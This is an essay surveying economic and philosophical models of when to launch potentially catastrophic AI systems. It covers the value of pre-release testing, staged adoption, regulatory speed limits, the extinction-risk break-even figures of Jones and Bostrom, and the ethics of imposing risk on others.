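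Launching now and never launching both have an expected value of 0. With either of the first two tests, even a developer who doesn't mind risk should wait. A risk-averse developer has a further reason to wait, because the perfect test improves the worst outcome from −90 to −1. With the useless test, waiting only lowers the expected value by 1.

The test doesn't have to be very good. If it identifies a share *q* of bad systems and wrongly rejects a share *f* of good ones, waiting is worth

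$$9q - 9f - 1$$

If the test never rejects a good system, waiting is worthwhile when the test catches more than one in nine bad systems. But a cautious tester who rejects half of the good systems and half of the bad ones provides no information.

Information is most valuable when the decision is close. If the chance of disaster were 5%, launching now would be worth 5 and waiting for a perfect test would be worth 8.5, so waiting would gain 3.5. At 10%, where launching breaks even, waiting would gain 8. At 20%, the developer would otherwise refuse to launch, and waiting would gain 7. A developer who thinks that a launch has zero expected benefit therefore has an unusually strong reason to look for a test.

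Waiting can also give engineers time to repair the system. If they could fix half of all bad systems during the delay, without finding out which ones were bad, the chance of disaster would fall to 5% and waiting would be worth 5 − 1 = 4.

The option can expire, though. Suppose a less careful rival, whose launch is worth −10, might launch during the delay. If the chance of this is *r*, waiting for the perfect test is worth 8 − 19*r*, so it beats launching now only if *r* is below about 42%. A race can therefore justify an early launch, but the developer needs to estimate how likely the rival is to launch first, not just show that a rival exists.

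Waiting also loses its advantage if the developer can withdraw a bad system quickly. If withdrawal would limit the loss to 9, launching now would be worth 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test.

### Adopting a technology gradually

A society can also use a technology in some sectors while it learns whether to use it in others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each switch to a new, faster-growing technology. If the technology turns out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

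A risk-neutral planner should adopt the new technology in a sector when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(d-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

On the left, *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the value of the old output the sector would lose plus the value of the lasting damage, where *d* measures harm, ρ is the discount rate and the two *g*s are growth rates.

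As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. If the initial probability that the technology is harmful is 10%, and the harm from a harmful technology would become apparent at a rate of 10% a year, the probability falls to 3.9% after ten years without a disaster. The planner adopts the technology first where it would do the least damage and extends it as confidence grows. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

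A technology that grows faster can deserve slower adoption. Suppose a sector's output would rise from 1 to 1.5, a sector that can't switch back would suffer net damage of 1.5 a year, and the chance of getting stuck is one half. With a discount rate of 5% and old technology growing at 2%, the planner adopts if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.92% when the new technology grows at 3%, but below 0.55% when it grows at 4%. The limit falls because damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result wouldn't hold for a harm that stayed the same size as the technology improved.

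In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators who can't tax each sector separately could temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

### If only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and also considers the opposite case, in which harms appear only through use. The second case is the most serious objection to waiting, because a planner who held a system back for a year would lose a year of its benefits and learn nothing.

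Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the system is harmful, damage of 100. With a 10% chance of harm, adoption in the first period has an expected value of 0. The chance of discovering that a system is harmful equals the share of the economy that uses it, so full adoption shows for certain whether the system is harmful, and society learns nothing if no one adopts it.

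If the planner can reverse adoption, she should adopt fully at once. The first period is worth 0 on average, but it shows her whether the system is good, so she can then keep a good system or drop a bad one. With a 90% chance that the system is good, a benefit of 10 if it is, and a 10% discount on the second period, that option is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. She should accept even an expected loss in the first period to learn this, as long as the chance of harm is below about 17%.

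If she can't reverse adoption, both extremes are worth 0. Full adoption would reveal a harmful system too late to do anything about it, and zero adoption would teach her nothing. The best choice is to adopt halfway, which is worth about 2. A harmful system then has an even chance of showing itself while half the economy is still free of it. Full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below about 5.5%, and no adoption is best above about 12%. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff functions. Some of the formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips and give slightly different numbers.)

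Gans's argument is persuasive for harms such as job losses and misinformation, which are hard to study in a laboratory and which a society can survive while it learns. He notes that recent calls for regulation mostly concern harms of this kind. But in the model, damage is proportional to adoption, so using the system in only half the economy halves the damage. Partial adoption, like any staged release, is much less useful if even a small release could cause the whole catastrophe.

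His objection also holds only if tests before release are nearly worthless. In the earlier example, waiting is worthwhile if the test catches more than one in nine bad systems and raises no false alarms. Developers' tests might not meet that standard for slow social harms, but assuming they would fail for every dangerous ability seems too pessimistic. The sensible approach is to test for catastrophic abilities before release and use limited releases to look for harms that people can reverse or contain.

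### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that society can learn both from using a technology and from waiting. They also assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what else the company might learn.

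Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then makes that level the maximum. The maximum therefore depends on what the regulator has learned by that date. The company may stay below it without paying any tax.

This rule gives the regulator the best possible guarantee against the worst case. A company that expands to the limit does what the regulator would have done. A company that stays below it may have learned something discouraging, or may be keeping its use of the technology low in case bad news arrives later. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, society should want it to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with this guarantee that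 gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. By contrast, a regulator that sets a budget for total risk may be tempted to renew it once a company has used it up.

*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by the same economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), explains why a tax on development could fail where a hard limit works. Each period without a disaster may make the company just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, although society would prefer it to stop. If the possible harm is large enough, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

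People can misread a good record in the same way. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Those lessons count in favour of having continued. But years without significant harm provide little evidence about a danger that appears only at a higher level of ability, and a regulator who raised the limit after each such year would make the mistake that the 2024 paper attributes to companies.

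## How much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify

A regulator who trusted an estimate of the danger from an AI launch would still need to know how much danger the benefits could justify. Jones and Bostrom each calculate a break-even probability of catastrophe, at which launching and not launching have equal expected utility. Launching at exactly that risk is a gamble with zero expected benefit, as measured by the utility function in the calculation, so someone who accepts that function should refuse to launch at any higher risk.

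Estimates of how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify range from about 2% to 97%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how long people will live and whose lives count.

### Jones's break-even condition

Jones imagines a planner who must adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. Adoption carries a one-time chance δ of killing everyone. If that doesn't happen, consumption grows faster than it otherwise would. Let *U*₀ be total welfare without AI and *U*ₐ total welfare if adoption succeeds. Extinction has a utility of 0, so the planner is indifferent when (1 − δ)*U*ₐ = *U*₀, and the break-even risk is

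$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_a}$$

Jones quantifies welfare using the value that Americans place on staying alive. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption, so a year of life has a utility of 6 if present consumption is set to 1. With a γ of 2, the utility function that fits is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 7.

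Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year, after allowing for births. A constant utility of 7 is then worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, people's utility is 1 short of 7 today, but ordinary growth of 2% shrinks that shortfall by 2% a year. The shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so the future without AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325.

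Now suppose AI brings an immediate singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption. The shortfall disappears and the future is worth 350, so the break-even risk is 25/350, or 7.1%. Jones's general formula for a singularity that doesn't lengthen life is

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)v} \times \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)g/d}$$

where *v* is the value of a year of life (6), *g* is ordinary growth (2%) and *d* is the discount rate plus the death rate (2%). With γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2. The first factor is small because infinite wealth would add only one unit to a year already worth six. The second is one half because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of that gain anyway. With γ = 3, the formula gives 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

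The table gives Jones's break-even risks for a singularity and for growth of 10% a year, with and without a halving of the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the first row. In the other two rows, infinite consumption is worth hardly more than 10% growth.

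The break-even risk also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. If it would stagnate, the future without AI would be worth 300 instead of 325, and the break-even risk for 10% growth with γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 12%.

These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Jones later published a version in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). His summary of that version in slides from August 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), gives 33% for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves the death rate. Only the 2% figure differs from the working paper, whose figure for γ = 2 is more than twice as high. The model may have changed between versions, because a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), describes one in which individuals and society discount the future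 at different rates. Anyone who quotes a cutoff should say which version it comes from.

### When the last year breaks even

The 33% comes from Jones's simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then exactly offsets the benefit of another year of growth. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. The 33% is the extinction risk accumulated by then, not the break-even risk for the whole gamble.

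At that point, only the next year of use has zero expected benefit. The 40 years together are well worth the risk, with an expected utility of 6.7 compared with 6 for never starting. The programme would break even only after about 95 years, when the total risk would reach 61%. With γ = 2, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%, and the programme would break even after about 10 years, at a total risk of 9.5%.

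If the yearly risk is 2%, an average American should never start, because a year of life is already worth more than five times yearly consumption. Someone with γ = 2 and half the average American's consumption should start, since a year of life is worth only 2.5 times what she consumes in a year. She should continue for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones cautioned that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

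### Why longer life changes the answer

If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the planner with γ = 2 would still accept an extinction risk of up to about 26%. Raising growth to 10% as well adds only three percentage points, so nearly all of the 29% in the table comes from longer life.

Utility levels off near 7 as consumption grows, but an extra year of life adds another six or seven units. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being in the same units, since a person who wants to survive cares about the total chance of dying, not its cause. A planner who didn't discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction to raise everyone's life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Discounting reduces the gain. In Jones's model, the discounted length of a life rises from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67, so longer life alone justifies a 25% risk, however high γ is.

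The effect of caring more about the future therefore depends on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the break-even risk with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for a singularity without longer lives, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%.

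The 91% figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future puts enormous weight on the extra people. He argues that a planner would accept a high risk even without this faster growth, using an example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%.

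### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette was not in danger to begin with.

He gets the 97% break-even risk by assuming that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, the break-even risk would be 67%.

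A launch at a 97% extinction risk resembles an extreme version of the rare-gain gamble. Everyone would almost certainly lose 40 years of life, and the small chance of gaining 1,360 years balances the average. Jones's launch at a 2% risk also breaks even, in its own units, but it is closer to the rare-loss gamble, with a small chance of losing everything and a large chance of a moderate gain.

Aversion to risk in life-years is a reason to refuse Bostrom's coin toss between doubling one's remaining years and immediate death. He models this aversion with a γ of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value length of life, which makes utility proportional to years raised to the power 0.74. Someone with 40 years left would value the toss as much as 31 years for certain, so she should refuse it. She should accept only if her chance of survival were above 1/2^0.74, or about 60%. Across his range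 for γ, from 0.15 to 0.35, the threshold is between 55% and 64%.

The same curve barely affects the choice between launching and never launching. If 1,400 years is worth 35^0.74 = 13.9 times as much as 40 years, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%. The 93% figure assumes that the curve, which was estimated from ordinary lifespans, still holds for a life 20 times as long as any of the people studied could expect. For someone who sees little value in living beyond 200, utility would flatten much faster.

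Discounting at 3% a year has a larger effect. It reduces 40 expected years to the equivalent of 18, and 1,400 to the equivalent of 33, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%.

### When launching later is possible

The 97% compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks when to launch if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the present yearly death rate (2.5%), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%) and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk of extinction. His timing formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

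$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + s}$$

At this risk, the chance of saving everyone by waiting a little longer balances the chance that some people will die before the launch. The launch should happen at a risk of about 19% if safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, and at 3.4% if it removes half each year. The table shows the delays the formula gives.

| Risk if launched now | 1% of risk removed per year | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
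|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is very fast, because the danger is soon gone. They are also short when research is very slow and the initial risk isn't extreme, because waiting achieves little.

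A developer who cites the 97% to justify an immediate launch is therefore using the wrong comparison, unless waiting wouldn't make the system safer. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, even the prospect of living forever raises the launch threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people who wait can still get the same benefit later.

A 3% discount rate lowers the extinction-risk threshold from 19% to 15%, because it makes distant years count for less. But if life after the launch would also be vastly better, discounting can raise the threshold, because it makes people impatient to reach that life. For an infinitely good future, discounting raises the threshold from 19% to 34%.

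Bostrom expects research to speed up once developers have the system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. Given this pattern, he concludes that the best pause often begins when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. It can even make sense to reach that stage faster, so that the most productive research starts sooner.

Bostrom also adds tests to the model. The developer starts out believing that the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, so a single pass lowers the average to 20% and a single failure raises it to 80%. The developer should launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, instead of fixing a launch date. The tests are weak, and Bostrom notes that they usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.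 A system that has passed several tests might still have a risk far above the cutoffs in Jones's model.

In Houlden's extension of Jones's model, AI brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause cuts that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare by up to 3.27% when utility isn't strongly curved and the planner either discounts little or gets the larger safety improvement. In the other cases, it lowers welfare by at most about 0.4%. Houlden urges caution about these numbers, and he later found that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

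Bostrom warns that a pause could in practice move development to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. He thinks a leading developer could more safely use its lead to pause and take precautions, because its pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up.

### From 2% to 97%

Bostrom and Jones make different assumptions about nearly everything that affects the break-even risk.

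| Assumption | Jones | Bostrom's 97% calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Faster growth, sometimes with longer life | Longer life |
| What has diminishing returns | Consumption | Nothing (later, years of life) |
| γ | 1.01 to 3 | 0 (later 0.26) |
| Life expectancy without AI | 100 years | 40 more years |
| Life expectancy with AI | 100 or 200 years | 1,400 more years |
| Discounting | 1% a year, net of births | None (later, usually 3%) |
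| Whose lives count | Everyone, including people born later | People alive now |

Jones assumes much greater risk aversion (a higher γ), but this explains very little of the gap. Within Jones's own model, the acceptable extinction risk can go from 2% to 97% while γ stays at 3 and growth at 10%.

| Assumption changed, keeping γ = 3 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None: AI doesn't lengthen life | 1.9% |
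| AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years | 26.5% |
| AI raises it from 40 to 1,400 years instead | 70% |
| The planner also stops discounting and counts only people alive now | 97% |

A planner with a γ of 3 for consumption is unwilling to risk her life for more wealth, but that γ doesn't limit the risk she would take to live longer.

A higher γ for years of life, by contrast, lowers the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's choice between 40 and 1,400 years, the break-even risk is 97% with a γ of 0 and 30% with a γ of 0.9. With a γ of 1 or above, it is zero, because immediate death then has a utility of minus infinity. So a γ of 2 for consumption can be compatible with accepting a 97% risk, while a γ of 2 for years of life means refusing any risk.

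The disagreement is therefore mainly about medicine and ethics. A developer that expects its system to make people richer but not to extend their lives much should use the low end of the range, even if it expects spectacular growth. A developer that claims the high end is relying on a cure for ageing, little or no discounting, and the view that people not yet born don't count.

### Objections to the high figures

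Each of those assumptions is open to challenge. Nobody has shown that a successful launch would produce a cure for ageing, but doubt about the cure has to be strong before it alone lowers the break-even risk much. If there is only a 10% chance of a cure, and people otherwise live their usual 40 years, a successful launch is worth 176 expected years and the break-even risk is still 77%. If the chance is 1%, the break-even risk is 25%.

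A better objection is that people might get the cure without superintelligence. In his slides, Jones suggests concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as one way to reduce the danger. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would justify a much longer wait. For example, if people expected treatments to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today.

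The high figures also leave out future generations. Bostrom does this deliberately and leaves the wider question to other work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. For humanity as a whole, the main danger in waiting is that some other disaster ends civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and safety research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, then under his timing rule a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until the AI risk has fallen to 0.9%. The same research schedule justified a launch at 19% when only existing people counted.

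Averaging life-years can also obscure who bears the losses. In Bostrom's main model, either everyone dies or everyone benefits, so each person faces the same gamble. But he suggests in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill nine people in ten and give the tenth 1,400 years of life would then count as an improvement, because the average rises from 40 years to 140. It would still be one with his γ of 0.26. Most people would call that a massacre, which is a strong reason not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone.

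People's interests differ even when they all face the same chance of extinction. Under Bostrom's timing rule with 10% yearly safety progress, someone with eight years left should want a launch once the risk falls to 54%, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait until it reaches 11%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social welfare do, would favour an earlier launch because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One could reply that many old people care more about their grandchildren than about a chance of living for centuries. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel, since younger people also care about their parents and grandparents.

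The surgery comparison fails most clearly over consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather live out their 40 years. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Even if a break-even figure shows that a gamble would be good for people on average, it doesn't follow that a developer may take it for them.

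### What reducing the risk would be worth

In the paper that accompanies his slides, Jones (2025) calculates how much a society should spend to make AI safer if AI is coming anyway. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average income. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

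The right amount also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and money could remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.75%. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%.

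Jones then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 8.1% of GDP a year. The best amount is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It is zero in 33%, mostly because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Giving some weight to a future population the size of the present one raises the average to 18.4%.

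Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, and Jones chose the ranges for illustration, so the averages shouldn't be read as a budget. His more modest suggestion, a third of 1% of GDP (about $100 billion a year), is easier to defend, although even that money would be wasted if researchers had no useful way to spend it.

Reducing the risk is also highly valuable when a launch just breaks even. In Jones's earlier model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, cutting the risk from 4.9% to 3.9% is worth about 3.4 years of present consumption for every person alive, at the value people now place on an extra dollar. If a short delay or modest research could achieve that, launching without it would be a serious mistake, even though launching would be no worse than never building the system.

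## Taking risks on behalf of other people

A launch with zero expected benefit may be too risky for many of the people it would affect. A developer who goes ahead chooses a level of risk for them that may be higher than they would have chosen themselves. Whose attitude to risk should count?

### Choosing for one person

A patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 18 can reasonably choose either. A risk-neutral patient takes the gamble, because it loses slightly fewer years on average. A patient with the risk function *p*² treats the gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of 3.4 years, and so prefers to lose two for certain.

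Now suppose the patient is unconscious and a doctor has to choose for her. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma distinguishes three answers:

- Permissive: the doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including her own.
- Required: the doctor must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or great caution, whatever she or the patient thinks.
- Deferential: the doctor must use the patient's attitude if she knows it or can reasonably find it out.

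Buchak finds it obvious that the doctor should defer to the patient, while Luc Bovens thinks the doctor may be more cautious than the patient would be, because she will feel responsible if things go badly. How people actually choose for others doesn't settle the disagreement. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others were only weakly related to what they predicted those others would choose, and were not consistently more or less cautious than their choices for themselves.

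Thoma argues that the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose the doctor gives a cautious patient the risky treatment and she loses no years of life. If she cared about avoiding danger as well as living longer, the doctor took something from her even though the treatment worked, and any reason to respect her values is also a reason to respect her caution. If she wanted only years of life, she got everything she wanted. Her caution might then matter no more than a habit of picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which a friend doing her shopping can ignore.

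This is awkward for Buchak, whose theory treats a risk attitude as a way of pursuing one's ends, not as one of those ends. She could reply that people have a right to decide how others pursue their ends for them. That is convincing for a patient's own treatment, which the patient would normally choose. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, applies the same idea to regulators of AI used in therapy and argues that they should defer to patients' risk attitudes when they know them. It is less clear that anyone has such a right over the launch of a system that affects the whole world, because that was never one person's decision.

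### Buchak's cautious default

Often nobody knows the other person's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might try heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

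Under her Risk Principle, people choosing for someone else should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If no reasonable person could reject a choice as too risky, nobody can fault you for making it. She contrasts this with buying someone ice cream, where most people's preference for chocolate is a reason to buy chocolate. The fact that most people would take a risk isn't a good enough reason to impose it on someone who might be in a sizeable minority who wouldn't.

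Even a default that sounds extremely cautious may offer limited protection against unlikely disasters. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. The risk function is then 1/6 at a probability of one half. If it is a power of *p*, the exponent is about 2.6, and a 1% chance of disaster counts as roughly 2.6%. A developer using this default would refuse the rare-loss gamble but accept it once the gain rose from 1 to about 2.6.

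Thoma objects that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain why being too cautious for someone is more excusable than being too bold. Thoma describes an argument by Hecht that a risky choice may be permissible when it offers someone below a decent minimum of welfare a chance of rising above it. A dying patient, for example, might reasonably complain that a regulator was cruel to withhold an experimental system in order to protect her.

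Buchak (2026) has since tried to justify the cautious default by comparing risks taken for one person with the distribution of benefits among several. Just as worse-off people may have a stronger claim to help, so may the versions of a person who would exist if things went badly. According to ANU School of Philosophy's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026), she argued that this comparison also explains why it can be wrong to impose a risk without consent but permissible to deny someone a chance of benefit. But her 2017 paper used the cautious default to argue for giving priority to the worse off, so the default can't get independent support from that priority. The comparison may also justify caution too broadly. Thoma points out that concern for a person's worst-off possible selves seems to justify caution even when everyone knows she is bold.

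### When respecting everyone makes things worse

Deferring to people becomes harder when a choice affects several of them. Suppose Ada is cautious, Ben is bold, and a coin toss determines how well off each will be under either of two policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ada 5, Ben 10 | Ada 5, Ben 0 |
| Y | Ada 10.1, Ben 5.1 | Ada 0.1, Ben 5.1 |

Both prefer X, which gives Ada a certain 5 and lets Ben gamble. But if it doesn't matter who gets which amount, Y is sure to turn out better. On heads, Y gives 10.1 and 5.1 instead of 10 and 5, and on tails it gives 5.1 and 0.1 instead of 5 and 0. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl presented this as a general dilemma, which *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises as a choice between acts that everyone likes less and acts that are sure to turn out worse.

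*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) shows that the conflict can arise even when people have the same attitudes to risk. Suppose Ada and Ben both make the usual Allais choices, preferring A to B and D to C. Then both prefer an arrangement in which Ada gets D and Ben gets A to one in which Ada gets C and Ben gets B. Yet whichever ticket is drawn, the two arrangements pay the same pair of prizes, though sometimes to different people. Adding a small enough bonus for both people to the second arrangement would make it certain to be better, but both would still prefer the first.

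In these cases, following Ada and Ben's preferences still seems reasonable, since each gets the kind of prospect they want. *Assessing risky social situations* has a more troubling example. Climate change might benefit people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or the reverse, and leave a much worse distribution of wellbeing either way. If nobody knows which will happen, each person's prospects may be no worse than before, so the change counts as harmless if we look only at prospects. An AI launch that was sure to ruin half the population and enrich the rest could also count as harmless if nobody knew which half they would be in.

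A regulator could instead evaluate each final outcome and then be cautious about which one will occur. Nebel shows that this has the opposite defect. Policy C gives Cat and Dan 32 each if a coin lands heads, and 56 and 24 if it lands tails. Policy D gives them 32 and 28 on heads, and 60 and 32 on tails. Cat and Dan each have better prospects under D, whatever their attitude to risk. But a regulator who puts three quarters of the weight on the worse-off person values both of C's outcomes at 32, and D's at 29 and 39. If it also puts three quarters of the weight on the worse outcome, C scores 32 and D scores 31.5, so it chooses C to avoid a risk that neither Cat nor Dan faces.

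These conflicts arise because gains and losses can fall on different people. If everyone fares equally well in each outcome, an option that is worse in every outcome is worse for each person, and nobody will prefer it. A pure extinction risk comes close to this case. Even then, people may disagree about how much risk to accept.

### People who may never exist

The choice is even harder if it affects who will be born. Buchak extends her default to decisions that mainly affect future people, because nobody can know their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew draws on this idea to argue that caution can favour extinction.

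Mogensen argues that respect for others' attitudes can't support either extension. He thinks respecting people means judging each person's prospects as she would and then combining those judgements, as in choosing X for Ada and Ben. But someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in futures where she doesn't exist, so her prospects have no overall value and the regulator has nothing to combine.

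The regulator could try to repair the method in several ways. She could count only people who are certain to exist, but then the method would give almost no guidance about the long-run future. She could assign a welfare of zero to people who don't exist, which Mogensen finds as incredible as assigning a temperature to logic. Or she could work out each person's prospects assuming that the person's population exists, and then be cautious about which population will exist.

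The working-paper version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) gives a counterexample to the last proposal. Two policies are identical except that, in one of three equally likely futures, the second adds a person whose life is worth living. Under the proposal with *p*², the first policy is worth about 6.7 and the second about 4.6. Adding the person means that two of the futures contain the same people, so the method combines those futures and applies risk aversion twice. Nobody is worse off under the second policy, so it would be strange to prefer the first out of respect for the people concerned.

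Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to others, not every decision that follows from it. A regulator could then average people's risk functions, giving more weight to cautious people, and apply the result to total welfare. This works when the population varies. But as Mogensen points out, it would permit a choice that every affected person opposes, which is hard to describe as respecting them. Deference can therefore help decide what risk a launch may impose on people now alive, but any duty to the people who might come after them needs a different basis.

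### Justifying a risk before or after

Contractualism, the moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply it to risky acts, contractualists must decide whether people may object to the chances they faced or to what actually happened to them.

The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Every child has good reason beforehand to prefer the riskier vaccine, but about 1,000 children will die if it is used, and each death is a much stronger ground for complaint than a paralysed leg.

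Frick and Aaron James argue that people should judge a risk by the chances it gives each person beforehand. This explains why societies may build roads and airports that will almost certainly kill somebody. But it also seems to permit too much, such as a lottery that selects a few people for fatal medical experiments. If the experiments would save many more people, the lottery could improve everyone's chances of survival. Frick answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable when it happens, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person the lottery had picked. Similarly, a developer who discovered after a launch that its system was going to kill people in one country couldn't justify continuing by pointing out that those people had once had the same chances as everyone else.

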